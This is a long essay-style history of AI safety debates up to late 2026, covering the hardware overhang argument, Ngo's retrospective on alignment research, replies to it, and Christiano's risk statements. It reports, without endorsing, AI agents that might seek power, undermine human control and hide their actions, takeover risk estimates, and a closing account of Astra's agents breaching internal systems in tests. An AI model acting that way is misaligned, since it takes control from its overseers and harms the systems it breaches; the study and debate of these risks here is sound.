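In August 2026, Ngo argued in *What just happened?* that the overhang argument had failed. People in AI safety had used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit AI progress later. He called this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor was always whatever no safety researcher had yet decided to work on. Some people in the field were working on visas for AI researchers, and others were considering a large European AI project.

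Hardware was the best remaining candidate for a limit, since chip factories are hard to build, but Ngo thought AI's success had weakened that limit too. AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies were spending more on capital projects than the world was investing in oil and gas production. Situational Awareness, an investment fund associated with the former OpenAI safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had just put $400 million into overcoming a key bottleneck in chip production.

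These figures measure spending, not how many extra chips it bought. One commenter thought chipmakers were already at capacity, so more money would not produce more or better hardware any sooner without a radically new way of making it. If so, the first row of the table is about right. The commenter's view seems plausible for a year or two, but less so over the decade or more that the argument is about, because investors can pay for new factories in that time.

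Another commenter thought the hardware boom would have come whenever the race started, and would have been steeper if it had started later. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames early acceleration for the whole boom. But someone who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing had come to doubt that things would have moved much faster if the excitement over language models had come four years later, after four more years of improvement in chips. If chips double in performance every two years, they improve fourfold in four years. Companies that make their training runs ten times bigger each year would use up that gain in about seven months.

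Another commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Everybody agreed that working on AI earlier would make it arrive earlier, the commenter wrote, but the claim was that progress would be slower at any given level of ability because less hardware would be available when AI reached it. The commenter conceded that impressive AI might attract more investment in hardware, which could undermine the argument, but had not worked through the details.

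### Progress through software alone

Ngo also objected that the argument fails if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that rapid progress no longer requires new chips. Scarce hardware would then not slow the final stretch of progress, as the case for acceleration assumed. Several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take this possibility seriously. Ngo doesn't expect it himself, but he argues that people who do can't also defend the earlier acceleration as a way to reduce the hardware overhang.

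Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, found this convincing. He defended much of the alignment research that Ngo criticised, but wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

The main reply was that even a software-only singularity runs more slowly on less hardware, since human and AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. The response to this was that such a singularity now looks most likely to happen in the next two or three years, when investment in hardware is growing fastest. If so, one commenter wrote, the effort to use up the overhang was "approximately pessimally timed", though the commenter still thought the question was open.

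The two histories can show how much each point matters. Suppose that, from 1,000 units onwards, AI also improves its own software, which multiplies the effect of the hardware.

| Assumption about software and hardware | Time near the danger, early history | Time near the danger, late history | Early history is better if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves 16-fold a year in both histories | 10 months | 7 months | 16 |
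| Software improves only 4-fold a year in the early history, which has less hardware | 16 months | 7 months | 5 |
| The same, but the early history's hardware supply grows 4-fold a year | 12 months | 7 months | 9 |

In the first row, the early history has four fewer years of preparation and three more months near the danger. The reply about slower software restores much of the benefit, and the rejoinder removes some of it. One commenter on the 2023 post guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. With *k* at 10, the early history would still be better in the last two rows, though only slightly in the last. So the possibility of fast software progress badly weakens the argument but does not refute it.

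Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Nate Soares reject the argument even for a world with no idle hardware. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that when a company finishes training a model, the chips used for training can run many copies of it. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might also find a way to run on far less. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, but a person needs only about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient.

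### What evidence would settle it

The effect on hardware is the easiest part to check. Analysts could compare the number of AI chips made since 2023 with what manufacturers had planned before ChatGPT. If the two are close, early success did little to change the supply. The future growth of computing power also matters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer to prepare and investors will want to see results before paying for the next one. If that happens before AI becomes dangerous, the reply about bad timing is much weaker.

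AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses what happens when a leading laboratory stops increasing the size of its training runs and later resumes. The laboratory might continue at its old rate or catch up with where it would have been. AI Impacts expects something in between, but doesn't know where. If laboratories don't catch up, a delay takes away little of the time spent close to dangerous AI, so there is hardly any benefit in having started early. Late entrants are an imperfect test of whether a laboratory would catch up, because they can copy the leaders.

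Researchers could also test how much software progress depends on hardware by giving the same AI research agents different amounts of computing power and measuring how quickly they improve a model. The value of *k* is much harder to establish. It is high if, as Christiano believes, most effective safety work comes late, but Soares has argued that alignment needs many steps that must be done in sequence, which would make early years harder to replace. One reader of Ngo's essay expected to remain unsure about the whole question until some time after AGI arrives but before superintelligence does.

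On the evidence so far, Altman's version looks wrong, because it depended on hardware staying scarce and he set out to make more of it. Christiano's more modest claim, that an overhang cancels part of the benefit of delay, may still be true, and it matters for anyone who wants to slow AI down today. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the ways a slowdown could do harm. Algorithms are harder to restrict than chips, so they would keep improving during a slowdown and make any computing power that escapes the rules steadily more capable. Carlsmith still wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down, in case they need it.

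## 2026: Richard Ngo's retrospective and the replies to it

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *What just happened?*, the second essay in a sequence on what went wrong in AI alignment. He had argued in the first that the AI safety community was learning badly from the past decade and was about to repeat its mistakes, for instance by trusting Anthropic as it had trusted OpenAI. The second is a history of the phrase "alignment research", which he thinks came to cover so much ordinary AI development that it lost its meaning.

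Ngo blames a habit he calls pragmatic alignment. People justified their work by its expected effect on how AGI would turn out, and hardly anyone would publicly say that a colleague was misusing this kind of argument. He thinks alignment researchers are no less ethical than other people with influence, and that they take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of similar size. That seriousness gives him hope that some of them will learn from this history. He includes himself in the criticism, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

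### From theory to chatbots

Ngo describes a chain of justifications that led further from the original problem at each step. Christiano began with theoretical work on alignment, then defended RLHF as a step towards better methods of supervision. Amodei defended larger language models as a step towards better experiments with human feedback. Each justification sounds reasonable, but the work they led to looks much like what a company would do simply to get ahead.

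Christiano gave the chain much of its credibility. He had argued that people might build AGI from existing methods, without any deep discovery about intelligence, and that the transition would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. Ngo thinks events have supported both claims. But Christiano was working at OpenAI, on projects that others there supported for different reasons, so people counted his successful forecasts in favour of the company's strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team.

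DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. The few people there who believed in AGI mostly thought that an AI would need something like a body, and Legg had set up a secretive group, nicknamed the "danger team", to train virtual characters in simulated worlds. Ngo quotes Mallaby's account that Irving knew OpenAI had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2 but couldn't say so, and that he urged his new colleagues to step up their efforts. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led the development of Sparrow.

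Hassabis, who had expected Sparrow's training method to fail, said afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". His testimony is useful, but it does little to settle the dispute between Habryka and Christiano, because he was comparing Sparrow with raw networks rather than with a model trained on good example conversations.

At Anthropic, alignment and product development explicitly overlapped. The company's first paper, from December 2021, presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that its researchers were inventing an assistant so that they had something to align, rather than aligning one that already existed. They later handed more and more of the feedback and testing to AI models. RLHF was meant to make better methods of supervision possible, but Ngo says that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came".

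One piece of Ngo's evidence for bad faith is weaker than he suggests. People at DeepMind argued that speeding up language models would help, because they were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to their language models, and Ngo takes this as a sign that the safety argument was insincere. But a short round of RLHF, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, is very different from training an agent by trial and error in a simulated world, so someone could sincerely fear such agents and still accept RLHF.

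### "Someone else would do it"

Ngo doesn't remember whether or how OpenAI's team justified the release of ChatGPT on safety grounds. He expects they reasoned that someone else would release such a product if they didn't. But in 2022 the companies most likely to do so were Anthropic and DeepMind, where people who also cared about alignment were building similar assistants and could make the same excuse. He calls this, at the very least, "a colossal coordination failure within the community".

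Even if each team is right about its own influence, the result could still be bad. Suppose three teams from the same movement can release a chatbot in months 0, 3 and 6, and no outsider can release one before month 24.

| Who holds back | First release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | None |
| Only the fastest team | Month 3 | 3 months |
| Only one of the slower teams | Month 0 | None |
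| All three teams | Month 24 | 24 months |

Each team can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve little, yet together they could delay the release by two years. In 2023, Christiano had warned Habryka against crediting separate causes with effects that add up to more than the total, but in this case they add up to far less.

The result depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If one of them could have released a chatbot in month 7, the three teams would have gained only seven months by cooperating. A critic of the essay listed groups that would have carried on without safety-minded researchers, including Google Brain, Facebook's laboratory and Nvidia. Another critic thought the community had sped up AI by two to four years at most, because other organisations were already scaling their computing as early as 2012. That upper limit is much longer than the weeks Christiano and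 Habryka had debated, but it covers everything the community did, not just ChatGPT.

One of the three companies, Anthropic, did hold back. It had finished training the first Claude some months before ChatGPT came out, but chose not to release it. One reader of Ngo's essay thought this may have been among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, and wasn't sure it was a good one. If Anthropic had gone first, Claude might now be the chatbot most people use, and Anthropic would have more influence with the public.

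Ngo's remedy is for people to choose as if they were also deciding for many others, since others may copy them or reason as they do. He thinks this would make people less likely to join a company they disapprove of in the hope of limiting the damage. A defender of working at AI companies applied much the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone who fears AI quits, only people who don't fear it will be left to build it.

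### What Ngo is confident about

Ngo is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and that a community that fails to hold them accountable can't be either. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. In the replies he explained that he was mainly criticising the amount of rationalisation, not the amount of harm. He thinks people with far too little integrity to be trusted on such questions made excuses for work that drove an enormous share of AI progress.

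Ngo's argument has a gap, because nobody can tell whether people achieved the opposite of what they wanted without knowing what they achieved. One reader pointed out that the researchers Ngo criticises mostly agree that acceleration is bad in itself but think that benefits can outweigh it. To show that they failed by their own standard, he would have to weigh those benefits. Ngo answered that he couldn't, because their defence rests on counterfactuals that are too hard to evaluate, and that he could only show that the arguments were skewed.

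Ngo's main example was Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF. According to Ngo, the original version of the post didn't mention ChatGPT or the striking results for InstructGPT, even though Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. This is a fair criticism of the post itself, but Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments.

Ngo wants the community to treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by being willing to criticise an employer. The same reader thought this would rule out too much good work, and preferred a world in which people do their honest best to predict the effects of their actions, even if they sometimes rationalise. Ngo's rule would also count against many critics of the three bets, because anyone who says RLHF did harm is also relying on a counterfactual.

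Ngo corrected himself when readers produced evidence. He had praised outsiders for keeping dangerous ideas to themselves and said that Amodei, by contrast, was unwilling to hold back even a paper as "directly acceleratory" as the one on scaling laws. One reader replied that the paper had been held for about six months before publication. Another reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the work. He still found it odd that a team would publish against its leader's wishes, but he retracted the claim and marked the retraction in the essay.

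This correction took a few comments, while others in this history took years. It was easy because the claim concerned one fact and Ngo's career didn't depend on it. He also kept an earlier passage that treats the paper's release as evidence that Amodei had no coherent plan.

He made a more important concession about RLHF itself after someone reminded him that Yudkowsky had praised the 2020 paper on summaries. Ngo said this moved him a little from thinking that the work "went badly in a predictable way" towards thinking that it was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He also granted that InstructGPT's well-known win over a much larger model might be much smaller after accounting for OpenAI having trained it to please its labellers.

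### Sam Marks asks for the benefits to be counted

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who had found Ngo's criticism of the overhang argument convincing, thought that one argument in the essay might give him a reason to change careers. He set it out in three steps:

1. He follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike.
2. Those people made things worse.
3. Therefore he should change his policy.

Marks accepted the first step at once. As he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have done the same. He also promised not to argue that this time would be different. For him, everything depended on whether Christiano and Leike had made things worse. He thought Ngo had documented the costs but assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

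He described several ways the state of AI could be worse today. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly refrain from doing so. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks without a measurable score, such as investigating how another AI system behaved. Marks thought all of this was probably due in large part to the decision to build AI from language models.

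Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. Marks accepted the distinction between luck and useful safety work, and neither could say how much each had contributed. The same counterfactual has to apply to both costs and benefits. If companies would have turned to language models anyway, safety researchers deserve little blame for the resulting boom and little credit for models that reason in plain English. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter said that taking responsibility only for the benefits is "a kind of accounting fraud".

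Marks also defended developing RLHF before methods such as debate, arguing that any scientist would want the simpler method as a comparison. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate was helping or whether the human ratings alone explained the result.

One reply to Marks was that companies will eventually fix any safety problem that is obvious and bad for business, so safety researchers who fix it first only help the company move on sooner. On this view, researchers would do better to spend the early years on obscure problems that no company has a reason to solve, even if most of that work fails. Someone objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being alarming enough to make the world stop until it is fixed. In that case there may not be enough time to do the work later, so starting early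 on obvious problems still has some value.

Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when the leaders of each country had sensible-sounding reasons for taking the next step in an arms race. Marks thought the comparison applied best to people who want their favourite company to win. He saw his own work as more like that of an engineer who improves the targeting of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make the army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy and extended it. In his version, the engineers belong to a peace movement, and their weapons are so accurate that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. New members then learn that peace work means improving weapons, and the movement can no longer tell its sincere members from people who just want to build weapons.

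Marks did not resign, but his career advice was closer to Ngo's than one might expect. He thought that speeding up one's preferred AI company was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He recommended independent organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as the safety teams at AI companies.

He also said that he publishes less of his research than before. Some of it is too routine to write up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue about publication with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. One of Karnofsky's reasons for wanting a careful company at the frontier was that competitors could copy its safety measures. Withholding research weakens that reason, because competitors can't easily copy unpublished work.

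### Rationalisation or honest disagreement

People also disagreed about what to compare the community's record with. One commenter argued that people make something worse only if it would have gone better without them. By that standard, the commenter thought, the AI safety community had clearly not made things worse, because alignment was further along at any given level of AI capability than it would have been without the community. The commenter added that, on a stricter standard, one could accuse effective altruists of harming animals because some of them chose to work on the long-term future instead of on animal welfare.

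Another commenter accepted this but thought the community had plausibly done worse than it would have by taking an obvious alternative, refusing to do capabilities work. Most of Anthropic's staff might then have been working on alignment, whereas the commenter guessed that 90 percent were working on capabilities. The commenter was also suspicious of how the aim had shifted over time from improving alignment to "empowering the good guys, aka ourselves". Both commenters may be right, since the community could have done some good while missing a much better option. But Ngo's term "pessimization" fits only if the community made things worse than if it had done nothing.

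A third reply offered a more mundane explanation than rationalisation. Alignment is poorly understood, so people who start from different assumptions will reach very different conclusions. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90 percent of the alignment work will see building more capable systems as partly an investment in alignment. Someone who cares more about how good the future is than about the odds of surviving to see it will also mind acceleration less. People can hold these views honestly even if the views are mistaken.

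The careers of some researchers support this. One commenter wrote that if people had mostly wanted prestige and influence, it would be surprising that Christiano and Hilton left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory. Ngo replied that he was thinking mainly of how people adopt their colleagues' views after joining a prestigious company, and that such a company has less to offer them after a few years. Irving also left, for the UK's AI Security Institute. He has written that safety work in AI companies improves safety but also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

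Honest disagreement is easier to distinguish from rationalisation if people say beforehand what would change their minds. Ngo recommends that they state the beliefs a decision depends on, and then admit it when one turns out to be false. His example is Amodei, who he thinks should have said publicly that Anthropic did not intend to advance capabilities. Employees and outsiders could then have reacted when it began to do so. Ngo noted in August that nobody at Anthropic had publicly resigned over this change. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly a few weeks later, though his complaint was about the conduct of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

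### Objecting and holding back

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher whom Ngo credits with being more open than most of his colleagues, thought the essay described many things correctly but not his own reasoning. He was on the company's reinforcement learning team but did not work on WebGPT or ChatGPT. WebGPT's supposed safety benefit was that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. Gao remembers arguing with everyone involved that this was obviously not a good reason to build it. When OpenAI's plans to speed up chip production came to light, he told colleagues "i told you so".

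At the time, Gao was researching what happens when a system optimises too hard for an imperfect measure. He no longer believes his original account of how this work would help alignment, though he is confident that it didn't advance capabilities.

If Gao's memory is right, the WebGPT team heard the objection while they could still have acted on it. His account also suggests that OpenAI's safety researchers did not all share the same illusions. But he raised the objection privately, inside the company, and the project continued. Gao gave this account after events had made him look right, as Habryka did when he recalled his early arguments against RLHF.

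Gao had been one of the main people who urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ngo had cited similar restraint by Janus as evidence of integrity. Gao thought less of his own restraint, because he wasn't sure that it had made any difference or that he would do it again.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, pointed out that people get almost no credit for such restraint. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed giving language models space to think and building software to help them act as agents. They saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so they wrote nothing about them and returned to theory. Over the next few years, the group had trouble keeping staff and finding money. Kulveit thinks that if the group had published the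 ideas, it would probably have grown and its members would have become more famous.

### Measuring whether safety tests track capability

Most of this argument relied on memory and judgment, but a researcher who worked on *Safetywashing* (2024) replied to *What just happened?* that part of the question can be measured. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika worked on the study, which follows their earlier advice to measure both capabilities and safety.

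The team took dozens of language models and combined each model's results on general tests into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. The invented example below has five models and two safety tests, and 5 is the best rank.

| Model's place in general ability | Place on safety test A | Place on safety test B |
|---|---|---|
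| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders have no overall relation. The correlation is 0.9 for test A and 0.3 for test B. A company can expect to do better on test A just by building a more capable model, so a good result there is little evidence of work on safety. To do well on test B, the company has to do something other than make the model more capable.

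Scores on about half of the real safety tests were highly correlated with general capability. These included tests of how well a model matches human preferences, which developers use to judge the results of RLHF. The team recommended that anyone who proposes a safety test report this correlation instead of relying on a verbal argument that the test is relevant.

The result supports Ngo's claim that people confuse the two kinds of progress, but it doesn't show that RLHF caused much of the capabilities progress. Because people tend to prefer smarter models, the correlation could be high whatever method the developers had used. A correlated test can also measure a real safety benefit, such as making fewer factual mistakes, though companies would probably have delivered that benefit without help from safety researchers. The study is also two years old, and one reader asked for results from 2025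 and 2026 models.

Ngo responded to the confusion differently. He tried for some time to rescue the distinction between alignment and capabilities, then gave up on it. He would now judge research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity, though nobody can calculate a correlation for either. Marks, who also doubts that the distinction is natural, warned that Ngo was overconfident in his ability to recognise real progress and could easily fall for an intellectual fad.

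### Christiano's statements in 2026

Ngo had singled out Christiano as the most influential of the people he criticised, while giving him some credit for writing a retrospective at all. On 9 September 2026, a few weeks after Ngo's essay, Christiano (2026) published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, which explained his decision to return to OpenAI. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he said joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

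Christiano gave two main reasons for his alarm. The first was that AI systems may soon take over AI research, and could then make more algorithmic progress in six months than people have made in nearly a decade. The second was that companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. Such agents might seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done, and he thought recent incidents suggested that this danger was no longer just theoretical.

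The second reason bears on his old dispute about RLHF, though he didn't mention that dispute. In 2023 he suspected that a model trained to seek reward would be only slightly more dangerous than an equally useful one trained by imitation. In 2026 he was more worried. But companies now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, and much of it relies on automatic checks instead of human ratings, so someone can fear this kind of training and still think it was right to develop RLHF in 2017.

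The statement divided readers on LessWrong, where Christiano also posted it as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One commenter, evidently Ngo, took the appointment as a commitment not to talk honestly about AI companies. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He had also resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, because of Christiano's influence on its strategy. Another commenter thought it a reasonable division of labour for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and lose their public voice while others stay independent.

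Readers also asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company when he left in 2021. He confirmed that he had, and that he had never addressed the matter publicly. He was presumably still bound by it in January 2023, when he published his defence of RLHF. He still conceded some criticism of ChatGPT's release in the comments, but his readers didn't know about the agreement and couldn't allow for it. One commenter who had been concerned about this found his explanation reasonable.

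By November Christiano was more alarmed. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent. Ten weeks earlier he had said 4 percent, which he called a rough statement of belief. He now saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

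He wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise China could steal a system during a period of very fast progress, and its developers could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw it going wrong. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the work on algorithms, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

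Nothing in these statements suggests that Christiano has changed his mind about RLHF. An earlier interview with Patel included chapters on how Christiano invented RLHF and on whether alignment research also advances capabilities. The chapters of the November interview cover takeover, theft, the case for a pause and what AI might soon be able to do. His call for a pause also fits what he wrote in 2023, when he expected most of the effective safety work to happen once AI was close to being dangerous, as he now thinks it is.

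## How long correction took, and why

The table applies the four dates from the background section to the three bets. The time since the bet follows each date in brackets.

| | Outreach to technology leaders | Grant to OpenAI | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | January 2015 | March 2017 | June 2017 |
| First public objection | 2021 (about 6 years) | Spring 2017 (weeks) | 2022 (about 5 years) |
| First public admission or defence | No clear admission or defence | January 2023 (5 years 10 months): no admission, defended | January 2023 (5 years 7 months): small speed-up conceded, defended |
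| First change in behaviour | 2023 (about 8 years), without an admission | 2020 (about 3 years), with no public reason | No correction: still defended |
| Point of no return | December 2015 (11 months) | July 2019 (2 years 4 months) | November 2022 (5 years 5 months) |

The outreach went on for years, and the table measures its lags from the Puerto Rico conference. Counting from the introduction to Thiel in 2010 would add four or five years to each lag in that column. The objection in the table is Nielsen's argument, which Berger described in a 2021 interview and Nielsen may have made earlier, and the change in behaviour is the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. Yudkowsky had condemned OpenAI by then, but he blamed its founders rather than the people who had warned them. In *What just happened?*, Ngo lists Yudkowsky and Karnofsky among the influential people who have not written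 a retrospective like Christiano's on RLHF.

Karnofsky's interview with Patel counts as the defence of the OpenAI grant. Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, had answered Hoffman in 2017, but only for himself. The end of the grant counts as the change in behaviour, though it may have had nothing to do with doubt. Kokotajlo and the 80,000 Hours job board did cite lost confidence in OpenAI, but that was in 2024, and neither had made the grant. Habryka remembers raising the objection to RLHF from about the start of 2021, which would shorten the lag for RLHF to three and a half years.

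The most debatable dates in the table are the points of no return: OpenAI's launch, Microsoft's first investment and ChatGPT's release. Under a stricter standard, RLHF's point of no return could be 2020, when OpenAI published its work on summarization.

Only OpenAI drew quick objections. Alexander published his six days after the launch, and Hoffman published his within weeks of the grant. Both had a named organisation and a published plan to criticise. The outreach consisted of conversations and introductions that most outsiders learned about later. In 2017, RLHF was a way to teach simulated robots to do backflips, and part of its five-year lag is the time the method took to become worth objecting to. Measured from the 2020 paper on summaries, the lag is about two years.

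In every column, the people responsible answered or changed course only after the point of no return. Karnofsky and Christiano were defending their bets, so in their view they had nothing to correct. But both spoke in January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release and nearly six years after Hoffman's objection. The timing suggests that they were responding more to an event everybody had noticed than to the argument against their bets.

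### Why it took years

The most innocent explanation for the slow correction is that nobody could see the results. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) examined how models like GPT-3 spread from OpenAI to other developers. His best guess was that GPT-3's release had sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, but his 90 percent range ran from one to 18 months. The effect of a single release was still that uncertain two years later. Judging a whole line of research means adding up several such effects and then deciding whether the total was good or bad.

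Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who asked Ngo to count the benefits of alignment work, pointed out that the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of not acting. Even people who review their past honestly may therefore give too much credit to action, especially action that brought them more power and so let them do more.

Weak feedback explains why people were unsure. Few of them said so, which Ngo blames on an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a habit of treating every bad outcome as an honest mistake. He adds that Altman's voice and manner signal sincerity so strongly that people who worked with him found it easy to explain away discrepancies.

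A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, said that the company monitored its researchers' public statements from 2018. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were advised to say that alarmism wasn't useful, that some people confused AI with the *Terminator* films, and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and then to move on to health or climate. Anyone who caused a controversy could expect a stern email. It took months of internal lobbying to relax the rule, and the resistance came from middle managers who didn't think AGI was near, not from the top. Researchers who couldn't comfortably say that AI was dangerous were unlikely to say that their employer was making it more so.

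Fear explains the delay before ChatGPT better than the delay since. One reader told Ngo that his contrarian essays had probably earned him more respect than his job at OpenAI had. Habryka said that among the people immediately around him, having worked at an AI company is "a pretty big hit to your reputation", particularly if the work was on capabilities. Someone else replied that this was true of a small circle, and that in the wider effective altruist world the companies' employees still seemed to be the experts with the money. So a critic in 2026 could gain or lose by speaking up, depending on whose opinion they cared about.

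Money and jobs give people a reason not to look too closely at whether their work is harmful. One researcher who replied to Ngo thought he could very likely earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, and said he turned this down because he did not want to die. Jan Kulveit doubted that most people could keep refusing. In his experience, their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, rather than them deciding to endanger everyone for money. He thought intelligence was no protection, because clever people are better at justifying their choices.

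The ties also extend to interviewers. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky on its podcast in 2023, the host disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the organisation's biggest supporter and that Karnofsky's wife was the president of Anthropic. Listeners could take this into account, but the interviewer still wasn't independent of the people involved. Williams draws a drastic conclusion from such ties and wants "humanists", people less open to handing the future to AI, to take over leadership from effective altruists.

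Financial interest only imperfectly predicts what people said. By January 2023 Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board and his wife was running a competitor, so criticising OpenAI would have suited his household, but he defended it. Christiano had signed OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, a more direct reason for caution than money, but he still conceded some criticism of ChatGPT's release. Pride in a past decision, or an honest belief that it was right, explains both cases at least as well as financial interest does.

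Kulveit's other explanation is that people get no credit for restraint, as his own group found when it kept quiet about its ideas and then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding. He added that this also distorts whom the community admires. In his example, Kokotajlo is famous for integrity because he joined OpenAI and then made a personal sacrifice to leave, whereas a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had never joined would have struggled to get noticed. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders usually can't tell someone who turned down an AI company from someone the company would not have hired.

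This helps explain why people were slow to act more than why they were slow to admit error. If staying out brings no recognition, people with doubts will join, and some will come to depend on the place they join. Kulveit's own group is a partial exception, since its funding has improved in 2026 and it is growing fairly fast, but he didn't think this changed his argument.

Nobody was in charge of the outreach, which also made it harder to correct. A commenter on Ngo's essay complained that AI safety has no boss, and that everyone defers to someone respected who doesn't want the responsibility. Open Philanthropy could at least have published a verdict on its own grant, but no one had the authority to say on behalf of dozens of writers, donors and conference organisers that warning Musk and Altman had been a mistake.

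Listing causes like these can make the delays look inevitable. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects to Ngo's view that activists are especially prone to bring about the opposite of what they want. It argues that most of the cases are ordinary failures with ordinary causes, and that people learn more by studying those causes directly. That seems right for at least part of this history. Self-deception isn't needed to explain why a funder moves on to other grants and never publishes a review.

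### People who held back

Some people did act early, before anyone could blame them for harm. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of not publishing its research by default, because it worried that the results might help others build more capable AI. This meant outsiders could not check the work, build on it or credit MIRI for it. Marks thinks such secrecy holds back science, and that researchers also hold it back when they avoid any question that sounds like capabilities research. It is unknown whether the policy slowed AI, since it could have done so only if the unpublished ideas were good and nobody else had them.

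OpenAI's delay of about six months in publishing its scaling-laws paper is easier to assess. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published Cottier's work, reports that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. They seem not to have realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Because the scaling-laws paper described that predictability, delaying it may have slowed competitors more than withholding code would have. Cottier similarly concluded that OpenAI's delay in publishing the GPT-3 paper probably slowed the spread of such models.

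But the delay did little harm to OpenAI, whose own researchers could use the results while its rivals waited for the paper. Whether that was a success or an ordinary trade secret depends on whether one trusted the company to use a longer lead for safety. By the end of 2022, Rethink Priorities put the chance that the top three developers would become more secretive about language models at 70 percent, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of such secrecy is caution.

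The people who kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting gave up more. Janus knew of the technique over a year before it became widely known, and publishing it would probably have brought some fame. Unless Janus and EleutherAI would have spread it much sooner, their silence gained the world less than a year or two, and Leo Gao isn't sure that it gained anything. The choice was still defensible, because they could not know how soon others would find and publicise the idea, and keeping quiet did little harm to anyone but themselves.

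All these people held back before they had evidence of harm, while they still controlled what they were worried about. Companies can also react quickly after something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, its latest model, after tests found increasingly sophisticated behaviour, including its agents breaching internal systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing down a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

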